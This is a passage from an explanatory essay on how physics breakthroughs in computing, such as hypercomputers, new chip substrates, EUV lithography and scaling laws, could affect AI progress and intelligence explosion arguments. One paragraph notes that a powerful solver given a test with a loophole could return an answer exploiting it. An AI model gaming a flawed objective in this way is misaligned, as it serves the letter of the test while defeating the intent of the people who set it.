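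The computer would also need unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed amount must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so an ordinary computer can in principle determine which. The real halting problem arises only for programs that can keep using more memory, and running such a program would take an endless supply of matter and energy.

Aaronson's main objection is that physics probably does not allow infinitely many events in a finite time. A machine that took half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, and so on would finish infinitely many steps in one second. But after about 144 steps, each step would be shorter than the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, below which physicists expect ordinary ideas of time to fail. Signals from an endless computation would likewise arrive at ever shorter intervals as the observer approached the inner horizon. Many physicists also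 suspect that realistic black holes do not have a stable inner horizon.

### Faster search and faster-than-light signals

Bao and colleagues found that several changes to quantum mechanics that would speed up search would also allow signals faster than light. The clearest example is a machine that copies unknown qubits, which quantum mechanics forbids. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart, and each has one of two entangled qubits whose measurements always agree. Bob makes ten copies of his qubit and measures them. If Alice has already measured hers, all ten agree. If she hasn't, each copy gives a random result, and all ten agree only one time in 512. Bob can therefore tell almost at once whether Alice has measured her qubit.

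The copying machine would also solve NP-complete problems. One gate acting on two copies can double a small probability, just as Bacon's time loop does, so repeated copying reveals a single solution among 2^n candidates.

Bao and colleagues examine four changes: copying, postselection, a different rule for probabilities, and a proposal in which black holes force matter into a particular final state. In each case, a polynomial relates the resources needed to send a signal to those needed to beat quantum search. They also calculate that, under the different probability rule, a machine with m qubits could search in fewer than √N/24 steps only if the rule's exponent differed from 2 by at least 1/(12m), or about 0.0008 for 100 qubits.

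This makes all four changes harder to believe, because faster-than-light signals could let an effect come before its cause. But it does not rule out every faster-than-quantum computer. Bao and colleagues could not extend the result to nonlinear theories in general, because such theories often do not specify what happens to one half of an entangled pair. *Superluminal signalling and chaos in nonlinear quantum dynamics* (2024) lists several nonlinear models that avoid faster-than-light signals, and Melnychuk and colleagues tested a theory that its inventors designed to avoid such signals.

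### Hardness as a principle of physics

Aaronson proposes that physicists treat the hardness of NP-complete problems as a principle, like the second law of thermodynamics. They could then reject a new theory that made these problems easy, just as they would reject one that allowed perpetual motion. The principle would rule out nonlinear corrections to quantum mechanics, closed timelike curves and devices that store numbers with unlimited precision.

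His main evidence is that known physics seems to offer shortcuts that fail for unrelated reasons. For example, a traveller could leave a computer on Earth, fly at nearly the speed of light, and return to find an enormous calculation finished. But an exponentially long calculation would require an exponential amount of energy for the trip. To make 2^100 seconds pass on Earth for each second on board, a one-kilogram ship would need as much energy as there is in 1.3 × 10^30 kilograms of matter, about 64% of the mass of the Sun.

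The weakness of the proposal is that a physicist in 1980 could have made the same argument about factoring and wrongly rejected quantum computers. Aaronson replies that factoring has special structure, whereas a fast method for NP-complete problems would make almost any search easy. This makes such a method more surprising, but it is not evidence that the method is physically impossible.

The argument now matters in research on gravity. Physicists have not agreed on a quantum theory of gravity. One alternative, semiclassical gravity, keeps gravity classical while matter obeys quantum mechanics. A particle in a combination of two places would then produce the average of two gravitational fields, and each part of its quantum state would be pulled by the other, making its behaviour nonlinear. Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas (2026) show in *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems*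 that a massive qubit could in principle use this effect to run the Abrams–Lloyd method. They conclude that gravity is probably quantum.

*A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) rejects that conclusion. It argues that making hard problems easy is not in itself a flaw in a theory, and that physicists have not traditionally treated limits on computation as basic assumptions. It also points out that the power of semiclassical gravity depends on what happens during a measurement, which the theory doesn't specify.

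Little is known about how powerful a computer based on a full quantum theory of gravity would be. In a simplified version of the theory with two dimensions of space, it would have exactly the power of an ordinary quantum computer. For our universe, Aaronson reports a suggestion by the physicist John Preskill that string theory might allow a computer to efficiently perform some operations that take a quantum computer exponential time. In several other theories, time is not clearly defined, so it is hard to say what it would mean to enter a problem and later receive an answer. Bao and colleagues call quantum gravity the strongest challenge to the quantum version of the Church–Turing thesis, but nobody has shown that it would help with NP-complete problems.

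### What AI would gain

A fast way to solve NP-complete problems would let AI developers find the smallest circuit that reproduces a set of data. Given a table of inputs and outputs, the problem is to decide whether any circuit with at most G logic gates gives the right output in every row. This problem is in NP because you can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it on each row. A developer could keep lowering G until no circuit worked.

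Such a circuit would often be a good predictor, because a short description of a large table has to use the patterns in it. Aaronson suggests that circuits for stock prices, the human genome or Shakespeare's plays might help someone predict the market, retrace evolution or write another play. Today's training methods also look for patterns, but they adjust a network's weights in small steps and are not guaranteed to find the smallest or best result.

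Ordinary search cannot do this even for small circuits. In a circuit with 1,000 gates, specifying each gate's type and two inputs takes about 24 bits, so the whole circuit involves about 24,000 yes-or-no choices. In a year, a gigawatt of today's chips could try every combination of only about 98 such choices.

A weak nonlinearity would also be slow. At the strength assumed earlier, a single run for 24,000 choices would take about eleven months, and finding the circuit one choice at a time would take 11,000 years. If the ordinary force changed the qubit a million times faster, the search would take four days. The total time grows with the square of the number of choices, which is efficient in the mathematical sense but too slow for the largest AI models. Even at that faster rate, finding a billion 4-bit weights for a language model would take about 300 million years, not counting the time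 each run would need to check the data.

Mathematics would benefit more directly. A computer can quickly check a proof written in a formal language, so an NP solver could find any proof of reasonable length. In 1956, Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that such a method could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions. A PP solver could also calculate exact probabilities in models where programs now have to estimate them from samples, and a PSPACE solver could also play games of limited length perfectly.

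None of these powers would supply missing data. If a table covers only half of the possible inputs, many circuits can match that half and differ on the rest, so the smallest is only a reasonable guess at the right one. A circuit fitted to past stock prices cannot predict the effect of an earthquake that left no trace in them. The solver also cannot compute the result of an experiment nobody has done, unless known laws determine it.

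These computers would still need to be given a goal. An NP solver needs a test that a program can run quickly, and it can return any answer that passes. A test for a valid proof is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write one for a wise policy or a trustworthy AI system. If the test had a loophole, the solver could return an answer that exploited it, and more computing power would not reveal that the test was wrong.

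## From discovery to installed machines

A discovery in physics adds no computing power until people build machines that use it and supply them with electricity and data. Superconducting switches have been faster than transistors for decades, yet almost all AI still runs on silicon. So how suddenly computing power rises depends on how long the work after the discovery takes and how much hardware factories can then make.

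### Seven stages

An effect seen in a laboratory first has to become a device, such as a switch strong enough to operate other switches. Many devices then have to work together as a circuit, with memory and data links that can keep up with it. A factory has to make the circuits with few defects, programmers have to adapt AI software to them, and a developer has to install them in a data centre.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is a well-documented example of how long it can take to get from a discovery to installed machines. Lithography prints a circuit by projecting its pattern onto a silicon wafer covered in light-sensitive chemicals, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. EUV machines produce light with a very short wavelength by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second with lasers. Because EUV is a factory tool rather than a new substrate for computing, the times for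 some stages below come from other technologies.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | First research on imaging with soft X-rays to first EUV images | 5 years (1981–86) |
| Device | Transistor to first transistor computers | 6–9 years (from 1947) |
| Circuit, fast case | Normal Computing's CN101, start of project to first test | 10 months (2024–25) |
| Circuit, slow case | Adiabatic logic, first full design to a chip with its own resonator | 32 years (1993–2025) |
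| Memory and links | Dense memory for superconducting logic | Unfinished since the 1980s |
| Factory process | EUV prototype machines to first products | 13 years (2006–19) |
| Software | NVIDIA's CUDA programming tools to AlexNet, the neural network that made GPUs popular in AI | 5 years (2007–12) |
| Data centre | xAI's first Colossus site, 100,000 GPUs in an existing building | 4 months (2024) |

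The stages overlap and each time comes from a single case, so their sum would not be a forecast.

With EUV, the engineering took much longer than the physics. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented the first images in 1986, and *EUV Lithography* reports that AT&T printed details as small as 50 nanometres in 1990. But the first products with EUV-made chips went on sale only in 2019, according to *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024).

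Most of those 29 years went into making the process fast and reliable. A commercial machine has to make hundreds of exposures an hour, for years, with little downtime. In the late 1990s, an American consortium led by Intel aimed to have a machine ready for factories in 2004. In 2005, the light source was still too weak and the masks that carry the pattern had defects. The price also rose, from the $15–20 million that suppliers quoted in 2001 to about $350 million in 2023.

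Meanwhile, the improvements in printing with 193-nanometre light made EUV less urgent. More money might have sped up development, since the US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV programme in the 1990s and the slump of 2001 cut research budgets. But after Intel, Samsung and TSMC committed $6 billion in 2012 to ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, the first products still took another seven years. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own account, puts the whole effort at four decades.

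### Few candidates beat the transistor

Many proposed substrates fall behind silicon before they reach a factory. In 2010 the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, an American research programme, compared possible successors to the transistor, but the groups developing them had made very different assumptions. Nikonov and Young (2013), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, therefore recalculated the results for 13 candidates using one set of rules. They assumed every device would work as intended and expected their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of two at best.

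For each device, Nikonov and Young estimated the area, delay and energy of a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. They calculated the number of additions per second on a square centimetre by dividing 1 by the product of the area and the delay. They also limited heat to 10 watts per square centimetre. A square centimetre of high-performance silicon could do 18.8 × 10^15 additions a second but would release 46.5 watts, so the limit cut its rate to 4.04 × 10^15.

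| Device | Delay (picoseconds) | Energy per addition (femtojoules) | Additions per second per cm², with heat limit (10^15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance silicon | 84 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Low-voltage silicon | 31,331 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Tunnel transistor, two semiconductors | 138 | 0.59 | 8.64 |
| Tunnel transistor, one semiconductor | 1,378 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Tunnel transistor, graphene | 331 | 0.23 | 3.60 |
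| Spin-wave device | 12,084 | 0.26 | 3.99 |
| All-spin logic | 26,261 | 20.78 | 0.48 |

Only one of the 13 candidates, a tunnel transistor, beat high-performance silicon under the heat limit, and only by a factor of about two. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it, so the gate can turn the current off with a smaller change in voltage than an ordinary transistor needs.

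The gigawatt comparison depends on energy alone, so it favours slower devices. The tunnel transistor made from one semiconductor used about a seventeenth of the energy of high-performance silicon, but it was only a sixteenth as fast. Ordinary silicon at low voltage already used just a sixth of the energy, though it was far slower than the tunnel transistor. These figures leave out long wires, clock signals and leakage. They also don't account for the advantage magnetic devices have in keeping their data when the power is off.

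Later rounds changed the details more than the conclusion. NIST's *NSCI Seminar* (2016) summarises a talk in which Ian Young again ranked tunnel transistors first on energy multiplied by delay. Pan and Naeemi's *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017) dropped five of the original 13 candidates because they were uncompetitive or few researchers still worked on them. One was the graphene tunnel transistor, which had the lowest energy-delay product in the 2013 table. Better models improved the figures for other tunnel transistors but worsened them for some candidates, including a graphene switch whose ratio of on to off current fell tenfold.

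Magnetic devices did much better when Pan and Naeemi tested them in a type of neural network. A single magnet can add up a neuron's inputs, while the electronic version needs an amplifier to do this. A device that does worse at ordinary logic might therefore still be useful for AI. But low power does not guarantee low energy per inference. *Benchmarking Physical Performance of Neural Inference Circuits* (2019) found that brain-like silicon chips drew less power than digital AI accelerators but used more energy per inference because they were slower.

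Nikonov also co-authored a more ambitious proposal from the company Kepler Computing. In *Solid-state transcapacitor*, Mathuriya, Kotlyar and colleagues (2026) describe a switch whose gate changes how much charge the channel stores, rather than how well it conducts. Charge moves back and forth, and much of the energy returns to the power supply. They estimate a possible hundredfold energy saving over silicon, but their results range from 19- to 329-fold, depending on the voltage needed to switch the material. The speed ranges from about a quarter of silicon's to 15 times it. Their experiments have shown that stress changes how barium titanate stores charge and that two capacitors can use this effect to invert a signal, but they have not yet reported a complete working device.

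### What the first 1 per cent would add

Once a new substrate is in production, even a small amount of it could matter. Suppose it is a thousand times as efficient as silicon and makes up 1% of the power used by AI data centres in its first year. The other 99% still provides 0.99 times the original computing power, and the new 1% provides 10 times the original, for a total of 10.99. For a share s and an efficiency gain g,

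total = (1 − s) + s × g

| Efficiency gain | 0.01% of power | 0.1% of power | 1% of power | 10% of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.9 |
| 100-fold | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2 | 10.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| Millionfold | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 | 100,001 |

The world's raw AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, an elevenfold rise takes two and a half years. If factories reached 1% in three steps, with the amount of new hardware installed rising tenfold each year, the same discovery would raise the total to 1.1, then 2, then 11 times its original level.

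Getting 1% of the power is easy compared with making enough hardware to use it. If each new chip is a thousand times as fast as a present one on the same power, the elevenfold rise needs only one new chip for every hundred already installed. But if each new chip matches the speed of a present one on a thousandth of the power, the rise needs ten times as many chips as all AI data centres now contain. Making only one of these for every hundred chips installed would raise total computing power by just 1%. Slow reversible chips would need even more factory output.

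Money for a first production line should not be hard to find. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. One per cent of that is $7.25 billion, more than the three chipmakers committed to ASML in 2012. But if the new chips cost as much as present ones and were no faster, that sum would buy no more computing than if it were spent on silicon chips, though the electricity bill would be lower.

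### Using existing factories or building new ones

Existing factories can make some of the candidates. Vaire's reversible chip, Extropic's random-bit circuits and Normal's CN101 all use ordinary transistors, which explains how Normal could produce a working chip within ten months of starting its project. Such designs could still bring large gains, though Vaire has measured only a 1.41-fold gain so far.

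Even a change to the transistor can take more than a decade to reach the market. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, demonstrated the FinFET in the late 1990s. It was still a silicon transistor and suited existing factories, but Intel did not sell processors that used it until 2012.

New materials are harder to adopt. IRDS's *Beyond CMOS* (2023), an industry roadmap, warns that they must keep their useful properties through the high temperatures and corrosive chemicals of manufacturing. Crystals grown on silicon also develop defects if their atoms are spaced differently from silicon's. This problem affects tunnel transistors made from compounds such as indium arsenide. The transcapacitor would also need its own new materials.

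Superconducting computers would need large factories to make Josephson junctions, plus refrigerators and cold memory. Nobody has yet invented the method of placing atoms that molecular mechanical computers would need. A discovery of this kind would have to go through most of the seven stages before it added much computing power.

Once an industry exists, though, improvements to its technology can arrive faster. Yen's *EUV lithography* reports that a sharper type of EUV machine became available in 2024, five years after the original entered mass production. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* dates the start of high-volume manufacturing with the new type to 2025–2026.

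### Could AI shorten the wait?

AI could speed up the stages that depend on searching and calculating. *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, an essay on a personal blog, lists results up to early 2026. In February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proved that certain interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, can happen under special conditions. Physicists had long assumed these interactions were impossible. Mario Krenn's team at the Max Planck Society used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors that outperform human designs. Krenn says an algorithm once took a few hours to find a solution that his team had failed to find in many weeks.

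The materials results show how experiments can hold up the process. Google DeepMind's GNoME system predicted 381,000 stable crystals, while a robotic laboratory at Berkeley made 41 predicted materials in 17 days. At that rate, the laboratory would need more than 400 years to make all 381,000. Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory screened 32.6 million materials in about 80 hours and had a working battery prototype within nine months. The screening took about 1% of that time, so faster AI would hardly have shortened the project.

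Normal's chief executive told ARIA that the company uses its own AI to design chips and that each generation of chips improves the next. Without a comparable project that did not use AI, it is hard to know how much time the AI saved.

Physical Superintelligence, a public benefit corporation, says it is building AI to reason like a theorist, test ideas like an experimentalist and carry discoveries through to commercial use. Its announcement, *Physical Superintelligence*, mentions a team of nearly 20 and investors who include leaders from OpenAI and NVIDIA, but gives no results. The author helped found the company, sits on its board and has a financial interest in it.

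Sceptics argue that AI recognises patterns in existing data, while physics advances through new concepts. This objection matters most for computers that need new laws of nature. Many other candidates use known physics and need better materials or designs, which AI can search for.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. But he doubts that even superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than human ones, because they would still depend on data from accelerators. Research on new switches is less constrained, since many of the experiments can be done in an ordinary laboratory. If AI sped up this work as much as Amodei expects in biology, the 33 years from the first EUV images to the first products would shrink to just over three.

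That is optimistic, because factory work is harder to compress than research. If AI had made the first 20 years of EUV's development instantaneous, the 13 years from prototype machines to products would have remained. Simulations could have reduced the trial and error in those years. But engineers still have to build each version, and some faults appear only after a machine has run for months. Robots and more laboratories could run more experiments at once, though they would not make a single long test finish sooner. AI is therefore most likely to bring a quick jump through a design that existing factories can make. (The next section covers how faster AI progress might feed back into this process.)

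### Who would control a new substrate

The first owner of a new substrate could gain a very large lead. If a developer with a tenth of the world's AI computing power bought all the new hardware in the elevenfold example, it would then have about 92% of the total.

Secrecy might protect that lead for a while, but several groups often work on the same idea. In 1986, the year Kinoshita presented his images in Japan, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a similar technology to the US government. Building EUV machines later required thousands of suppliers, and the consortia shared results at annual workshops from 1999. A chip design that an existing factory could make would be easier to keep secret, because fewer companies would need to know how it worked.

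Patents offer a different kind of protection, a temporary exclusive right in exchange for publishing the invention. Nikon sued ASML for infringement in 2001, and ASML and its lens maker Zeiss settled for $145 million, but ASML still won the market. Intel led the American consortium that paid for the research, and Intel gained rights to the resulting inventions, but VerWey reports that Samsung and TSMC shipped the first EUV-enabled products.

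The supplier, ASML, gained the most lasting control. It is the only company that sells EUV machines, although it makes only about 15% of each machine itself. This is partly because the US government would not let the consortium license its technology to Japanese lithography companies. The Netherlands now blocks Chinese firms from buying EUV machines. A new substrate could create a similar bottleneck around a rare material or a special machine.

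A physics breakthrough could get around the present dependence on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Vaire made its reversible-computing test chip with a 22-nanometre process, while chipmakers began using EUV in production only at 7 nanometres. If such a chip became competitive, a country without EUV machines could manufacture it.

Export controls on finished chips have a related weakness. The US rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. At 4-bit precision, NVIDIA's Rubin scores 140,000. A chip with a hundredth of Rubin's speed at the same precision would score 1,400, below the rules' lowest threshold of 1,600, even if it used a hundred-thousandth of the power. A limit based on energy per operation would cover such a chip, but regulators would still have to decide what counts as an operation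 in a machine that draws random samples instead of multiplying numbers.

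## What a given jump would do for AI

If a new substrate gave a developer a thousand times as much computing power, the developer could train a much larger model, let existing models reason for longer, run more copies of them, run each copy faster, or do more experiments on how to build the next model. Some of these uses need fast serial steps, which must run one after another, while others only need a lot of work done in parallel.

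### Five uses for extra computing power

| Use | What a thousandfold jump could provide | Serial or parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | A run with a thousand times as many operations | Mostly parallel, but each update waits for the last |
| Longer reasoning | One answer a thousand times as long, or a thousand attempts | Serial for one answer, parallel for separate attempts |
| More copies | A thousand times as many conversations or tasks at once | Parallel |
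| Faster copies | Nearly three years of work in a day | Serial |
| More experiments | A thousand times as many trial runs | Parallel, though each run takes as long as before |

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones. A data centre full of slow reversible chips could therefore run an enormous number of copies of the model, but each copy would produce tokens slowly. Superconducting circuits are better suited to running each copy faster, if their memory can supply data quickly enough.

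Separate attempts can replace one long chain of reasoning only if someone can tell which attempt worked. If each attempt at a proof has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. A computer can check all of those attempts, but it would be much harder to tell which of a thousand business plans were good.

More copies also have to coordinate. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *New report*, which introduces his paper on how AI might improve itself, mentions the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team called the World. In the discussion below it, one participant judged that teams of up to five people scale fairly well, but that returns drop steeply for groups of a hundred or more. Another replied that computers are better than people at dividing up a search through chess moves.

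Researchers disagree about whether faster copies would be more intelligent. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that speed alone does not increase intelligence, using the example of a dog that thinks faster. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that most intelligence tests are timed, and that an old Intel 286 processor could recognise live speech if it ran fast enough. But the 286 would also need a speech-recognition program, so speed helps most when a system already has a method that works.

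### A millionfold jump in a scaling law from 2022

For larger training runs, a published formula gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and measured each one's loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. They fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N (the model's adjustable weights) and the number of training tokens D:

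L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms together make up the reducible loss.

The original numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding made the error worse. The faulty fit recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, their own large model. The corrected formula agrees with 20:

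L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training takes about 6ND operations. For a given number of operations, the best N and D both grow roughly as the square root of that number, and the reducible loss falls as its 0.178th power. A millionfold jump therefore calls for about 1,190 times as many parameters and 840 times as much data, and it cuts the reducible loss about twelvefold. (The original fit gives 1,800 times as much data and a cut of 8.5-fold.)

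The table applies the corrected formula to Chinchilla and to runs a million times smaller and larger. The last column is e^(−L), the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth of Chinchilla's operations | 59 million | 1.7 billion | 1.84 | 3.66 | 2.6% |
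| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.97 | 14% |
| A million times Chinchilla's operations | 83 trillion | 1,180 trillion | 0.013 | 1.83 | 16% |

The first millionfold increase raises the typical probability more than fivefold, while the second barely changes it. The second could still matter a great deal. The loss averages over all tokens, and most are either easy to predict or unpredictable, so a large improvement on the few that depend on hard reasoning, such as the result of a long calculation, would change the average very little.

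The formula is also least reliable where the jump is largest. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, more than twice the reducible loss left in the last row. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further a run is from those used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide computing between parameters and data, so the need for far more data is better supported than the twelvefold cut in reducible loss.

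### Where the data would come from

According to the corrected formula, a training run the size of Grok 4's would ideally use about 36 trillion tokens, and one with a million times the computing power would need about 30,000 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how much data exists, and they later revised their figures for 2024.

| Source | Trillions of tokens |
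|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Indexed web | 510 |
| Whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to an equivalent amount of text | 300 |
| Video, converted in the same way | 1,350 |
| Needed after a millionfold jump from Grok 4 | 30,000 |

Even the whole web, including images and video, would supply only about a sixth of the data. After removing low-quality text and allowing for some repetition, Villalobos and colleagues put the useful stock of text at about 400 trillion tokens. A training run with the ideal balance of model size and data would use all of it at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, only a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. The researchers expected developers to reach that point between 2026 and 2032 without any breakthrough in physics.

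With a fixed amount of data, a developer can spend the extra computing on a larger model. But when model size and data are ideally balanced, the model-size term makes up only 51% of the reducible loss, so even an infinitely large model could remove only about half of it. This supports a claim in the online essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* that more computing without more data would make today's models faster but not better. One reply points out that scaling laws describe a particular training method, and that people learn from far less text than language models do.

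Extra computing can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how best to train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. Its best method repeats the text many times, uses much stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combines several separately trained models. This method needs about a fifth as much data as the standard one to reach the same loss. In the corrected formula, a fivefold saving in data would allow about 29 times as much computing. However, the experiments used only 200 million tokens, about a seven-thousandth of Chinchilla's data, and the paper only projects that the saving persists at larger scales.

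Models can write some of the extra text themselves. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a Meta study based on more than a thousand models, found that training only on rephrased web text was no faster than training on the original. Models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast when there was plenty of data. Training only on textbook-style synthetic text worked notably worse. A developer with far more computing power could therefore produce useful synthetic text, but these results don't suggest that this text could replace most of the human writing used in training.

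### Reinforcement learning and smaller training runs

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, and training strengthens the methods that succeed. This requires problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, rather than ever more text. It gives developers another way to use extra computing power, but the benefits may level off.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the success rate R after an amount of computing C with an S-shaped curve:

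R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the starting rate, R_max is the ceiling, and C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its possible gain. Suppose R₀ is 20%, R_max is 80% and b is 1. The success rate is 50% at C_mid, 74.5% at ten times C_mid and 79.9% at a thousand times C_mid. After that, more computing raises the success rate very little unless a better method or a better starting model raises the ceiling.

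A simpler formula adds the same number of percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that both formulas fit existing runs very well, but that their predictions are highly reliable only up to twice the computing already used, and only for mathematics and average scores. A millionfold jump is about twenty doublings, so these curves cannot reliably predict its effect.

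Capability can also rise while training runs shrink. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pretraining run.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments and models that the company never released. A jump in computing power might therefore help AI most by letting researchers try more ideas, even if their best models stayed the same size.

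### How far all the gains could go together

Forethought estimates how much effective compute could grow before it reached physical limits. The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | Training could become far more efficient than human learning |
| Chip technology | about 6 | Chips approach the Landauer limit |
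| Production on Earth | about 5 | AI uses 100 times its share of electricity, and solar power raises total energy use 3,000-fold |
| Production in space | about 9 more | Solar collectors capture the sun's entire output |

The total possible increase is about 32 orders of magnitude, or 23 without leaving Earth. A physics breakthrough would mainly affect chip technology, which accounts for about a quarter of those 23 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise the gain from chips further.

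The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP, 5 orders of magnitude less than the 10^29 it assumes for GPT-6. It then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution is unlikely to have found the best way to learn. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

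The 10^29 figure was an extrapolation from earlier GPT models. If we use Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 instead, the first gap shrinks from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the midpoint falls to about 10. If we use Carlsmith's range for the brain, the estimate of human learning is also uncertain by about two orders of magnitude either way.

Comparing training with a human lifetime may also be unfair because evolution had already prepared the brain to learn, as the sceptical essay's author argues in reply to comments. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of data, so evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. AI developers can also start from existing models instead of repeating all the earlier work.

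Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, a gain of 12 orders would take about 30 years. A gain of about ten orders is therefore possible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the limits on chips.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when people have much more computing power than their best software can use well. If someone then finds a better method, AI can improve suddenly because the machines it needs are already there. A physics breakthrough could create an overhang by raising computing power before developers knew how to use it. The overhang would be smaller if installing the new hardware took years, since developers could adapt their software in the meantime.

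The end of a large training run creates another kind of overhang, because the hardware that trained the model can then run many copies of it. A finished model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to produce a token, a third of the number needed to train on one. If a developer trained a model like Chinchilla in 30 days, the same hardware could produce 4.2 trillion tokens in the next 30, enough for about 160,000 copies each writing ten tokens a second. After a thousandfold jump, the developer could run 160 million copies. Memory limits would reduce both numbers, but a developer could still run a very large number of copies of the first AI able to do a researcher's job as soon as its training ended.

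### Could AI research accelerate itself?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The argument holds only if AI can do the research, better AI makes the research go faster, new improvements do not become harder to find too quickly, and no other input runs short.

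How much of the research AI can do sets a limit on the value of extra hardware. Many economic models treat research as a single quantity of labour, so enough first-year students could always match one outstanding scientist. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. If computing power is unlimited, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, but those tasks still hold up the work. With Tadepalli's central estimate of how well one task can make up for another, total research can grow at most by these factors:

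| Share of research tasks AI can do | Largest possible gain from unlimited computing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6-fold |
| 90% | 370-fold |
| 99% | 130,000-fold |

A millionfold jump that came when AI could do half the tasks would therefore speed up research less than sixfold. The same jump a few years later would speed it up far more if AI could do nearly all the tasks by then.

Good's argument also assumes that a more intelligent AI is better at improving AI. The philosopher David Chalmers assumes that the ability to design better systems rises in proportion to intelligence. Walsh objects that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. Yampolskiy, who considers this probably the strongest objection to an intelligence explosion, replies that a system better than people at everything would also be better at AI research.

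Whether progress then speeds up depends on what Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings take just under three years if each takes 13% less time than the last, but ten years if each takes 15% more. Yampolskiy points out that shrinking returns can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. However, that sum takes about 272 million terms to pass 20.

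Cunningham and colleagues try to measure these returns with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on fixed hardware if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the recent gain per point is 9%, although it seems to be rising. If the gain is below 15%, a jump in hardware would speed up progress for a while, but the effect would fade.

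That temporary effect could still be large. In the data Cunningham and colleagues use, a hundredfold increase in training compute adds about 30 points to the index. If each point makes AI research 9% more productive, 30 points would make it about 13 times as productive. This assumes that both relationships hold far outside the observed range and that the developer can find enough data.

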